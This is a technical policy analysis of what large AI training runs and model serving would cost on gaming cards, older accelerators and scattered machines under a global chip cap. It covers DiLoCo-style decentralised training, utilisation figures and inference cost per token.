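Those estimates predate 2025, and the discount has since disappeared. At its launch price of $1,999, the RTX 5090 offered 105 trillion operations per second per $1,000, about 2.7 times as much as an H100 at $25,000 and just short of the institute's range. By June 2026 the median price was $4,299, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*, and by mid-September third-party sellers were asking $6,500 to $9,500. At $6,600, the card offers less rated speed per dollar than the H100 and little more than half as much as the B300. It also trails the B300 at 4 bits, with about 250 trillion operations per second per $1,000 against the B300's 340.

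If the RTX 5090 returned to its launch price, the run would still cost $2.98 million on those cards. Even if the cards were free, it would cost $2.5 million, three times as much as on B300s. Most of that $2.5 million is for hosting and electricity. The B300 has more than four times the RTX 5090's rated speed per watt and, with the assumed difference in utilisation, does almost nine times as much useful work per watt.

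To finish 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, a laboratory would need about 143 B300s or 3,060 RTX 5090s. At eight chips per server, the B300s would need 18 servers and about 0.3 megawatts, while the RTX 5090s would need 383 servers and about 2.6 megawatts. The RTX 5090 servers also have slower links between them, which is the main reason for assuming lower utilisation.

Training must be split across several chips when a model doesn't fit in the memory of one, even if the links between them are too slow to do this efficiently. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes for each of the model's weights, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 1,120 gigabytes before it has processed any text. Holding that takes four B300s, with 288 gigabytes each, or 35 RTX 5090s. It would take only 14 RTX Pro 5500s, with 84 gigabytes each, which is why the table lists a slightly higher utilisation for that chip than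 for the RTX 5090 despite its slower memory.

More cards also mean more failures. If each chip fails once every 50,000 hours (another assumption), 143 B300s have a failure about every two weeks and 3,060 gaming cards have one every 16 hours. In an ordinary training run, one failed chip stops all the others, and the run resumes from the last saved copy of the model. Saving often limits the lost work but takes time, especially over the gaming cards' slower connections.

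IAPS lists further obstacles that the formula leaves out. Gaming cards fit awkwardly in data-centre racks, buyers get little support, and the licence for Nvidia's driver software forbids data-centre use of many of these cards. The institute thought a determined engineering effort could probably manage these obstacles. Under a global cap, Nvidia might drop the licence condition, because the condition protects sales of data-centre chips, which Nvidia could no longer make freely.

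### Scarcity and dear electricity

A cap would raise the prices of the B300 and the H100. The table below shows the cost of 10²⁴ FLOP, in millions of dollars, if their prices double or rise fivefold and everything else stays the same. The last column uses the original chip prices but raises the price of electricity from $0.08 to $0.30 per kilowatt-hour.

| Hardware | Late-2026 prices | B300 and H100 at twice the price | B300 and H100 at five times the price | Electricity at $0.30 |
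|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 0.82 | 1.27 | 2.59 | 0.97 |
| H100 | 1.13 | 1.75 | 3.63 | 1.29 |
| A100 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.94 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2.51 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 2.94 |
| RTX 5090 | 4.07 | 4.07 | 4.07 | 5.32 |
| RTX Pro 5500 | 4.23 | 4.23 | 4.23 | 5.28 |

At double the price, the B300 is still the cheapest, but the A100 becomes cheaper than the H100. At five times the price, the A100 is the cheapest. The Ascend also becomes slightly cheaper than the B300, though the difference is much smaller than the likely error in either figure. Both Nvidia cards remain the most expensive, unless the RTX Pro 5500 really has the higher speed, in which case it is also cheaper than the B300.

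Buyers who need hardware for training therefore seem likely to turn first to older accelerators, then to new chips made on older nodes, and last to gaming cards. But the supply of A100s cannot grow, and their owners would soon notice the shortage. If the B300 sold for five times its normal price, they could raise the price of an A100 from $10,000 to about $22,000 before the B300 became the better buy.

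Multiplying the prices of both capped chips by the same number is also a simplification. Under a cap that counts chips, scarcity would add the same dollar amount to each price. If the B300 sold for five times its normal price, that amount would be $160,000. With $160,000 added to the price of each H100, the run would cost $5.1 million on H100s. That is more than on any of the other hardware, including gaming cards, so nobody would use a permit on an H100.

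The point at which gaming cards beat the B300 depends on two things that a cap might change, their price and their utilisation:

| | RTX 5090 at $6,600 | RTX 5090 at its launch price |
|---|---|---|
| 20% utilisation | B300 at 8.4 times its price | B300 at 5.9 times its price |
| 40% utilisation | B300 at 3.7 times its price | B300 at 2.5 times its price |

The launch price is plausible. TechRadar notes that the same silicon sold for $1,999 in a gaming card and now sells for $11,400 in a Chinese bulk order or $17,999 at an American reseller. The extra memory falls far short of explaining the difference. Today's prices mostly reflect scarcity rather than manufacturing costs, so the wafers and memory freed by a cap could lower them, unless demand from laboratories kept them high.

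Expensive electricity makes substitutes less competitive. At $0.30 per kilowatt-hour, the cost of the run rises by 17 per cent on the B300 and by 31 per cent on the RTX 5090, and the B300's price would have to rise almost elevenfold, rather than 8.4-fold, to make the RTX 5090 competitive. Expensive electricity can also offset some of the effect of scarcity. With the B300 at five times its price, the Ascend was slightly cheaper for the run when electricity cost less, but at $0.30 the run costs $2.73 million on the B300 and $2.94 million on the Ascend. A shortage of grid connections would also favour the B300, since a site with a fixed supply of power can do almost nine times as much training with B300s as with RTX 5090s.

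### Quantity and completion

A cost per FLOP is useful only if buyers can get the hardware at the price it assumes. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, and orders from China as a whole passed six million. One of Reuters' sources had heard from Nvidia that partners might receive only 5 to 10 per cent of what they asked for. Another said that Nvidia could make at most three million cards worldwide in 2027. If most orders go unfilled, $11,400 is well below the price that would balance supply and demand. At the American list price of $17,999, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost $5.5 million instead of $4.2 million.

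The B300's price needs the same caution. On the assumptions above, a new B300 at $40,000 is so much better that an A100 would hardly be worth installing even if it were free. If companies still pay for A100s, presumably many of them cannot get a B300 at that price, and the 2026 shortage has already moved the real market partway along the table.

The formula also assumes that the run succeeds. It uses average utilisation, so it treats a cluster that fails to produce a model as different only in degree from one that works at 20 per cent. When the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still could not complete a training run, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia. The Ascend chips did almost no useful work for that model, and a lower price would not have changed the outcome.

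## Experiments in training models on weak or scattered hardware

The cost of training on gaming cards depends heavily on their utilisation, which the comparison with the B300 put at 20 per cent. Experiments in 2026 measured about the same utilisation on cards connected over the internet, and far higher utilisation for a small model on a cluster of RTX 5090s. All of these experiments were far smaller than a leading laboratory's training runs. The largest run on scattered machines of any kind used roughly a thousandth of the computation needed for the biggest models of 2025.

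### How engineers divide a training run

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how wrong its predictions are, and work backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which is one number per weight giving how that weight should change. A rule called the optimiser then uses the gradient to adjust the weights.

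In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe the main ways to divide training among chips. In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The gradients from all the copies are then averaged so that every copy gets the same update. Pipeline parallelism puts the first layers on one chip, the next layers on another, and so on. Each chip passes its intermediate results to the next, and gradients pass back through the chips in reverse order.

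Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside every layer across chips, so the chips must combine partial results many times before a text gets through the model. Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token (a word or part of a word) through a few of many sub-networks called experts. It puts the experts on different chips, so each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back.

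The table gives rough amounts for a model with 8 billion weights in 32 layers. The model represents each token with 5,120 numbers, processes texts of 4,096 tokens and sends 16-bit numbers. The last row is for a model that uses eight experts per token.

| Method | What the chips send | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole gradient | Once per step | 32 GB from each copy |
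| Pipeline parallelism | Intermediate results, then their gradients | For every text, at every boundary between stages | 42 MB each way |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results | For every text, about four times per layer | About 10 GB from each chip |
| Expert parallelism | Token data | For every text, out and back in every expert layer | Up to 0.7 GB per layer on the way forward, and as much on the way back |

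A step can cover thousands of texts, so the last two methods need very fast links. Nvidia's links inside a server carry hundreds of gigabytes per second, while the network between servers carries tens, so engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within one server. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which have slower links, so it avoided tensor parallelism and limited how many servers each token could be sent to.

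### One exchange over three links

Suppose several machines train that 8-billion-weight model by data parallelism. The gradient is 16 gigabytes, and with the usual averaging method, each machine sends about twice that, or 256 gigabits, per exchange. A run of 500 billion tokens in batches of 8.4 million tokens takes about 60,000 steps, and the machines exchange gradients once per step.

| Link | Speed | One exchange | 60,000 exchanges |
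|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre network | 400 gigabits per second | 0.64 seconds | 11 hours |
| PCIe 4.0 slot | 256 gigabits per second | 1 second | 17 hours |
| Home internet, uploading | 60 megabits per second | 71 minutes | 8 years |

The first speed comes from a cluster of 4,088 H100s that the AI company Imbue described. The second comes from a server with eight RTX 4090s in *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026), and the third is a typical consumer upload speed from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

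The PCIe slot, which connects a card to the rest of its computer, looks surprisingly good, but it only links cards within one computer. A cheap cluster might connect its computers with 10-gigabit network cables, and the exchange would then take 26 seconds.

The 26-second exchange takes up a larger share of training time when more cards split the work. Each step needs about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If an RTX 5090 does 84 trillion useful operations per second while it computes, 100 cards finish the computation in 48 seconds and 1,000 cards in 5. The exchange takes 26 seconds in both cases, so the larger cluster would spend most of its time waiting. A slow link therefore limits how many cards can usefully work on one model, though training is still possible.

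### Synchronising rarely

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed exchanging weights only once every few hundred steps. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Every group of chips starts with the same weights, θ, and its own share of the data.
2. Each group trains alone for H steps with an ordinary optimiser and arrives at its own weights, θₘ.
3. Each group works out how far it has moved, θ − θₘ.
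4. The M groups average these differences: Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ).
5. A second, "outer" optimiser uses Δ to update θ. Every group takes the new weights and returns to step 2.

If the outer optimiser only subtracted Δ from θ, the new weights would be the average of the groups' weights. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over part of the updates from earlier rounds and gives a much better model than plain averaging.

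On a standard collection of web text, eight groups did as well as fully synchronised training with 1/500 as much communication. In the example above, that would cut the home connection's transfer time from eight years to six days.

Later methods reduce the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues, instead of in one burst. SparseLoCo sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 differences, rounds them to 2-bit numbers, and adds what it left out to the next round. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used SparseLoCo with an exchange every 30 steps. Each exchange was 146 times smaller than a full one, so the machines sent over 4,000 times less data than they would have with a full exchange at every step.

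Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) deals with hardware failures, which would be frequent in a large cluster of gaming cards. It splits the chips into groups that train independently. A central program combines the weights from the groups that are ready, and the others catch up later. Google simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. A single synchronised group did useful work 40 per cent of the time, even though it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Splitting the chips into 16 independent groups raised this to 86 per cent. The failures were simulated, and the real experiments used around a thousand chips.

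These savings can come with a loss of model quality, and estimates of the loss differ. The original experiment found none with eight groups. Epoch AI calculates from later results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the training computation. If the loss kept growing at the same rate, a run with 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a normal run for the same result. Nobody knows whether it would, because runs so far have had at most a few dozen groups.

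DiLoCo also requires every group to hold the whole model, a limitation that matters more for weak hardware. At 16 bytes per weight, even the 8-billion-weight model takes 128 gigabytes, the full memory of four RTX 5090s. Avraham and colleagues avoid this with pipeline parallelism, in which each card holds only a few layers. They designed the model so that the results passed between stages could be compressed about a hundredfold.

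The approach should work better for larger models. If a model's layers become twice as wide, the traffic between stages doubles but the computation quadruples, so each card has more time to send its results. The advantage shrinks if the model needs more stages to fit into the cards' memory.

### The main runs over the internet

In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1 on groups of H100s in different places. Lidin and colleagues then trained a model seven times as large, also on powerful data-centre chips. The closest test of uncapped hardware is Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues trained in May and June 2026, mainly on gaming and workstation cards.

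| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Chips at one time | Up to 112 H100s | Usually 130 to 160 B200s | About 100 machines, mostly with gaming or workstation cards |
| Computation | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP |
| Efficiency | Computing 82% of the time | Computing 94.5% of the time; about 22% utilisation | 24% utilisation |
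| Result | 32.7% on MMLU | 67.1% on MMLU | Error close to that of a conventional run |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. INTELLECT-1 scored only a little better than that, and worse than Meta's Llama 2 7B, which scored 41.7 per cent after training with about 40 per cent more computation. Covenant-72B scored slightly above Llama 2 70B's 65.6 per cent, although Meta had used almost twice as many tokens. That comparison somewhat overstates the method's strength, since Llama 2 dates from 2023 and training data have improved since. Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model also trained over the internet, did no better than guessing, scoring 24.2 per cent after 1.2 trillion tokens.

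The 94.5 per cent for Covenant-72B is the share of time the machines spent computing, with 20 minutes of computing for every 70 seconds of exchanging data. But in those 20 minutes, each group of eight B200s processed only about 12 million tokens, which works out at 24 per cent of its rated speed. Including the exchanges, utilisation was about 22 per cent, slightly below that of Pluralis-8B.

The Pluralis run used 330 outside machines, with about 60 connected at any one time. Of these machines, 55 per cent had RTX 4090s or 5090s. Most of the rest had workstation cards, though 22 per cent had the L40S, a data-centre chip without HBM. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and training continued throughout. Per unit of rated speed, the network processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster training a similar model.

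The result looks better than volunteers alone could have managed, partly because Pluralis supplied 44 of the machines itself, including all those for the first and last stages. Utilisation in those stages was 36 to 39 per cent, compared with 19 to 22 per cent in the middle stages, where the volunteers worked. The conventional run used to check the model's error stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. It also used the same compression, so the comparison does not show how compression affected the error.

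The last stage was the bottleneck, but Pluralis decided against adding machines to it because more copies of that stage might have drifted apart and slowed learning more than the extra speed helped. The difficulty of keeping the copies in agreement, as well as the supply of volunteers, therefore limited the number of machines.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, suits scattered machines better than earlier stages do. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the optimiser makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference and needs little communication between machines. For INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, Prime Intellect used the output of more than 800 machines, and generating the attempts took four times as much computation as updating the weights.

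### Gaming cards in one cluster

Under a cap, a laboratory would probably put its gaming cards in one building rather than connect them over home internet lines. This can make utilisation much higher, at least for small models. *Puro-2B* (2026) reports about 73 per cent utilisation on a cluster of RTX 5090s, for a model with about 2 billion weights. The team chose the cards on cost, even though Nvidia slows down their AI arithmetic.

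If RTX 5090s could sustain 73 per cent utilisation on a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the run's cost would fall from $4.07 million to about $1.1 million, roughly the same as on H100s. But a run of that size would normally train a far larger model, which would have to be split across many cards. *Puro-2B* avoids that problem by training a small model.

Using fewer bits per number also helps. *LLMQ* (2025), a training program for gaming cards, ran up to about 50 per cent faster with 8-bit arithmetic when the model was large enough. Accelerators can also use 8-bit arithmetic, so it does less to close the gap between them and gaming cards.

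Other software gets around the cards' small memory by keeping most of the model in the computer's ordinary memory. *MegaTrain* (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight model on a single RTX 3090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes, at 30 trillion operations per second. At that speed, training it on 280 billion tokens would take about 25 years. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* used eight RTX 4090s to adjust all the weights in models with up to 32 billion of them, but it measured speed over ten steps instead of completing a run. Such software makes it practical to adapt an existing model on cheap hardware, but training a large one from scratch still takes many cards.

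### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the computation used to train models such as xAI's Grok 4. The upper end of that range implies about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, some 1,300 times as much as for Covenant-72B and 19,000 times as much as for Pluralis-8B.

The ratio is probably larger now, in late 2026. Epoch AI found that the compute used in frontier training runs was growing about fivefold a year. If that growth has continued, frontier runs now use 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 6,000 times as much as Covenant-72B and 100,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B.

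Internet training runs have grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, which suggests that the gap with frontier runs is closing. If they kept gaining on the frontier at the same rate, they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI also thinks frontier-size runs over the internet are technically feasible, because developers have not yet combined many of the bandwidth-saving methods.

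More recent runs support the opposite reading. Covenant-72B came out about 15 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much computation. That is growth of roughly fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier. The 20-fold figure is high largely because the first runs were tiny. Conventional projects outside the leading companies are growing too. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run on donated GPUs of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

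Epoch AI doubts that projects training models over the internet will catch up with the leading companies this decade, because it expects them to run short of hardware. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Better methods may not narrow the gap, since the leading companies can use them too. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen large data centres.

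Under a cap, frontier runs would grow more slowly, and laboratories with billions of dollars to spend would buy gaming cards. Today's internet runs are small mostly because the start-ups and volunteers behind them have limited resources. Their size is therefore weak evidence of what large laboratories could do, and the measurements of utilisation are a better guide.

At 20 per cent utilisation, repeating a training run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days would take about 1.7 million RTX 5090s and 1.4 gigawatts of power, not counting losses from infrequent synchronisation. Chinese companies have ordered workstation cards in comparable numbers, so that quantity is conceivable. But Pluralis-8B used only about 100 machines at a time, so it is weak evidence of how well a cluster more than 16,000 times as large would work.

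## Why weaker hardware does better at running models than at training them

A million gaming cards training one model would have to keep synchronizing its weights. If they ran a finished model, they would hardly need to communicate, because each card or small group of cards could hold its own copy and serve its own users. The speed of generating an answer for one user also depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and gaming cards are much closer to the H100 in bandwidth than in arithmetic. This advantage shrinks when many users share a chip, and little of it remains for very large models.

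### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a sparse model, which means that it uses only some of its weights for each token. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 116.8 billion weights, and 5.13 billion of them are active for any one token. The weights in its experts take 4.25 bits each. The others must take about 16 bits, since that brings the total to the size of the published file, 65 gigabytes. For each token, a chip therefore has to read:

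3.59 billion expert weights × 4.25 bits ÷ 8 = 1.9 GB

1.54 billion other weights × 16 bits ÷ 8 = 3.1 GB

Decode speed for one user cannot exceed the chip's memory bandwidth divided by the 5 gigabytes of active weights it reads for each token. For an H100, the limit is 3,350 ÷ 5, or 670 tokens per second. Arithmetic takes far less time than reading the weights. Each active weight needs one multiplication and one addition, or about 10 billion FLOP per token, which the H100 can do in a hundredth of a millisecond, while reading the weights takes 1.5 milliseconds.

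Prefill speed depends on how fast the chip does arithmetic, because the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together and so can use each weight for thousands of them after reading it once.

| | A100 | H100 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Reading the weights for one token | 2.5 ms | 1.5 ms | 2.8 ms |
| Arithmetic for one token | 0.03 ms | 0.01 ms | 0.05 ms |
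| Highest decode speed for one user | 400 tokens/s | 670 tokens/s | 360 tokens/s |
| Arithmetic for a prompt of 8,000 tokens | 0.26 s | 0.08 s | 0.39 s |

In theory, the RTX 5090 processes the prompt at 21 per cent of the H100's speed but generates the answer at 54 per cent. One card has too little memory for this model, so three would have to share it. If each held a third of the layers, the cards would read their layers in turn, and the limit for one user would still be about 360 tokens per second.

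Real speeds are much lower than memory bandwidth would allow, and they differ less between chips. Martin (2025), in *AI On-Premises*, measured about 190 tokens per second for one user on an H200 and 160 on an RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of graphics memory. Their bandwidths would allow 960 and 360. The H200 needs about one millisecond to read the weights, but each token took more than five. The remaining time was probably spent on the delay in starting each of the model's many small operations, which faster memory does not shorten.

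Cards that Nvidia sold to cryptocurrency miners in 2021 come close to a controlled experiment. The CMP 170HX has the same basic silicon as the A100 and almost as much memory bandwidth as the 40-gigabyte A100, but Nvidia deliberately slowed its arithmetic. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic ran at 1/32 of the speed the silicon should reach. Recompiling the software to avoid one blocked instruction raised that to 1/2.

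Xing then ran a small language model, with 1.5 billion weights, on the mining card and compared its speed with an A100's, after allowing for the card's fewer cores and slightly lower bandwidth. Prefill reached only 14 to 45 per cent of the expected speed, while decode reached 39 to 78 per cent. The loss of arithmetic therefore slowed decode less than prefill. The card itself is of little use to a large buyer, because it has 8 gigabytes of memory and Xing roughly estimates that only 12,000 to 37,000 were sold.

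### Many users on one chip

A chip that answers one user at a time wastes nearly all its arithmetic. Operators therefore batch requests: the chip reads a weight once and applies it to the next token of every user's answer. The decode analysis in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) implies that each step takes at least as long as the larger of these two times:

reading: (weights + users × cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

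arithmetic: users × FLOP per token ÷ arithmetic speed

The cache holds intermediate results for the text so far, so the chip does not recompute them for every new token. Each user has a separate cache.

Suppose a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, has 8 billion weights of 8 bits each, and the chip computes in 16 bits. Ignoring the caches, an RTX 5090 reads the weights in 4.4 milliseconds and reaches its arithmetic limit when serving 58 users at once. An H100 reaches its limit at 148. The H100 produces 1.9 times as many tokens as the 5090 when each serves fewer than 58 users, which matches its advantage in memory bandwidth, and 4.7 times as many when each serves more than 148, which matches its advantage in arithmetic. Heavy batching therefore removes much of the advantage that weaker hardware has in decode.

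Memory size limits the batch too. Once the weights are loaded, the H100 has 72 gigabytes left for caches and the RTX 5090 has 24, so the H100 has room for three times as many users.

In Martin's tests, going from one user to 64 raised the RTX Pro 6000's total output from 160 to 2,688 tokens per second, while each user's speed fell from 160 to 42. The H200 produced only 5 per cent more at 64 users, but it could also serve 128, with a total output of 3,968 tokens per second. Martin ran these tests within weeks of the model's release, and better software has since widened some of the gaps between chips.

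### Separate copies

Requests from different users are independent, so an operator can send them to different machines. In *RTX 4090 vs RTX 5090 vs RTX PRO 6000*, Trifonov (2025) tested cases where a model fits on one gaming card and cases where it doesn't. The servers had one, two or four cards and handled up to 400 requests at once, each with a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer. A company that rents out such cards sponsored the work.

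| Memory the model needs | Four RTX 4090s | Four RTX 5090s | One RTX Pro 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 24 GB (a copy on every card) | 8,903 tokens/s | 12,744 tokens/s | 8,425 tokens/s |
| About 96 GB (one copy across four cards) | 1,731 tokens/s | 4,622 tokens/s | 3,169 tokens/s |

Four RTX 4090s running the small model produced 3.9 times as much output as one and slightly more than the RTX Pro 6000, but they produced barely half as much as the RTX Pro 6000 when running the large model. Trifonov attributes the weaker result to the slow connection between cards, though the large model also left the RTX 4090s almost no free memory for caches. At the sponsor's rental prices, running the large model cost $0.156 per million tokens on four RTX 5090s and $0.113 on the RTX Pro 6000.

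Tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across the cards, didn't help much either. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) reports that adding a second RTX 5090 sped up answering questions about long documents by 14 to 29 per cent. With 64 short requests at once, two cards were slightly slower than one.

Separate copies of a model avoid this problem because they can answer requests without exchanging gradients. Even a server generating 12,744 tokens per second sends out only about half a megabit of text per second. A home internet line that takes 71 minutes for one exchange of gradients could carry the output of more than a hundred such servers.

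### Fewer bits and fewer active weights

More models fit on weak hardware when each weight takes fewer bits. With 16-bit weights, gpt-oss-120b would need 234 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of three H100s. As published, it fits on a single 80-gigabyte A100, according to vLLM's *GPT OSS*, a guide to running the model with that widely used serving program.

Weights stored in fewer bits also take less time to read. On an RTX 5090, Knoop and Holtmann ran a model with 8 billion weights 1.6 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, and used 41 per cent less energy per token. The model's scores on three standard tests fell by about 2 percentage points. A model with 12 billion weights lost about 4 points on two of the tests.

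A sparse model has to fit in memory in full, but the chip reads only some of its weights for each token. An H100 running a dense model the size of gpt-oss-120b, at 4.25 bits per weight, would have to read 62 gigabytes per token, which would limit it to 54 tokens per second for one user. The limit for gpt-oss-120b itself, which is sparse, is twelve times as high. Sparse models therefore suit hardware with plenty of memory but modest speed, such as Apple's desktop computers. Batching reduces the benefit, because different users' tokens go to different experts, so a chip serving many users reads many more of them.

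The combination gives very old chips a use. A lawyer built a server for $9,450 from 12 second-hand V100s, the data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2017. Downing (2026) reports in *Lawyer's $9,450 private AI server of 12 used Nvidia V100s* that it runs DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a recent sparse model, with 4-bit experts at up to 184 tokens per second on code. That is fast enough for one person to work comfortably, but a company with thousands of users would care more about total output, which this figure doesn't measure.

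### The cost of a token on old and new accelerators

Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, compares the cost of a million output tokens on four Nvidia accelerators. It divides each chip's spot rent by the number of tokens the chip can produce. "Full use" assumes the chip is never idle, while the base case assumes more typical use.

| | A100 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
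|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, full use | $0.12 | $0.27 | $0.35 | $0.15 |
| gpt-oss-120b, base case | $0.29 | $0.64 | $0.98 | $0.47 |
| Llama 2 70B (dense), full use | $0.28 | $0.26 | $0.32 | $0.16 |
| Llama 2 70B (dense), base case | $0.75 | $0.68 | $0.81 | $0.39 |

The A100, released in 2020, is the cheapest of the four chips for the sparse model, but for the dense model the B200 costs little more than half as much as the A100. This makes sense because a sparse model does less arithmetic per token, and arithmetic is where the A100 is weakest.

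The exact ranking is much less certain. Ornn took the sparse results for the A100 and H100 from third parties who had set up their servers differently, and it estimated the dense result for the A100. Ornn also has a commercial interest in the market for computing power, which it sells data on, and the paper openly argues that old chips keep their value.

Another test suggests that $0.12 is low. In *NVIDIA A100 80GB PCIe (2x)* (2025), a server with two A100s produced at most 1,674 output tokens per second on the same model. At about $1 per card per hour, that is $0.17 per million tokens if only one card was working, as the recorded settings suggest, or $0.33 if both were. Both were probably working, because the recorded energy use implies more than 500 watts and each card has a limit of 300. Newer software could account for some of the difference.

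The B200 may also be much better value than Ornn's figures imply. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* compares chips at equal reply speeds. At 117 tokens per second for each user, a million tokens cost $0.029 on the B200 and $0.124 on the H100. These figures are lower than Ornn's partly because they include prompt tokens and are based on a large owner's costs instead of rents. But they also make the H100 4.3 times as expensive per token as the B200, compared with 1.8 times in Ornn's results. If SemiAnalysis is right about that ratio and Ornn is right that the A100 costs 44 per cent as much per token as the H100, the B200 would cost about half as much per token as the A100.

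An A100 that cost twice as much per token as a B200 would still be a serious substitute under a cap, because the two would cost the same per token if the B200's hourly cost doubled. Rental prices complicate such comparisons. If customers already pay for each chip roughly according to what it can produce, costs per token will tend to converge, and a small cost advantage for one chip is weak evidence of how much work it can do.

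### Large models, long texts and fast replies

Workstation cards are much less cost-effective than B200s when the model is very large. Qwen 3.5 397B has about 397 billion weights, so even at 4 bits it needs about 200 gigabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of two RTX Pro 6000 workstation cards. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a million tokens at $0.177 on RTX Pro 6000s and $0.030 on B200s, at the slowest of three reply speeds. SemiAnalysis prices an hour of the RTX Pro 6000 at $0.68 and an hour of the B200 at $1.73, so each B200 produces about 15 times as many tokens per hour.

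On these figures, the B200's hourly cost would have to rise almost sixfold before the workstation card became cheaper. That disadvantage is about as large as the one gaming cards have in training. The disadvantage is larger still against Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which joins 72 chips with very fast links. In SemiAnalysis' comparison, running the same model costs $0.017 per million tokens on that system, against $0.194 on the workstation card. Leading laboratories spread the experts of their models over many linked chips, so gaming cards are a poor fit for their biggest models.

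Long texts reduce throughput because the caches grow with every token and batching cannot share them between users. On an RTX 5090, Knoop and Holtmann measured 411 tokens per second with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and 232 with prompts twice as long. CloudRift's benchmarks show a similar pattern across chips. *RTX PRO 6000 vs H100, H200, and L40S* (Trifonov, 2025) reports that the workstation card beat the H100 on models that fit on one chip, at a 28 per cent lower cost per token, but that linked H100s and H200s were three to four times ahead when a model needed eight chips. Two months later, *Blackwell Dominates* (Trifonova, 2026) reported that, with prompts and answers of 8,000 tokens each, the B200 had up to 4.9 times the workstation card's throughput and the lowest cost on every model tested.

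To reply faster, an operator must put fewer users on each chip, so each weight the chip reads serves fewer people. On Qwen 3.5 397B, the workstation card's cost is 5.9 times the B200's for the slowest replies in the comparison and 7.2 times for the fastest. Linked accelerators can also speed up a single answer by reading different parts of each layer at the same time, but slow connections largely prevent this.

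Some operators can work around the uneven demands of prefill and decode by running them on different chips. Huawei, for example, designed the Ascend 950PR for prefill, where its slow memory matters less.

How much more energy weaker hardware uses per token depends on the chip it replaces. In Martin's longer test, the RTX Pro 6000 was nearly as efficient as the H200, producing 5.6 tokens per joule to the H200's 5.8. The B200 is much more efficient than the RTX Pro 6000, at least for large models. It does 15 times the work on Qwen 3.5 397B and is rated at about 1,000 watts to the RTX Pro 6000's 600, so it does about nine times as much work per watt.

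### Generating text to train on

Reinforcement learning blurs the line between inference and training, because generating the model's attempts at problems is inference. Measurements of a step's duration show that this generation takes most of the time:

| Source | Share of time spent generating text |
|---|---|
| *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) | 65 to 72% |
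| *History Rhymes* (2025), code model, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| *History Rhymes*, mathematics model, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| *History Rhymes*, answers up to 32,000 tokens or longer | Over 95% |

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Gholipour and Assuncao (2026), collects earlier measurements with a similar range, from about 70 to over 90 per cent.

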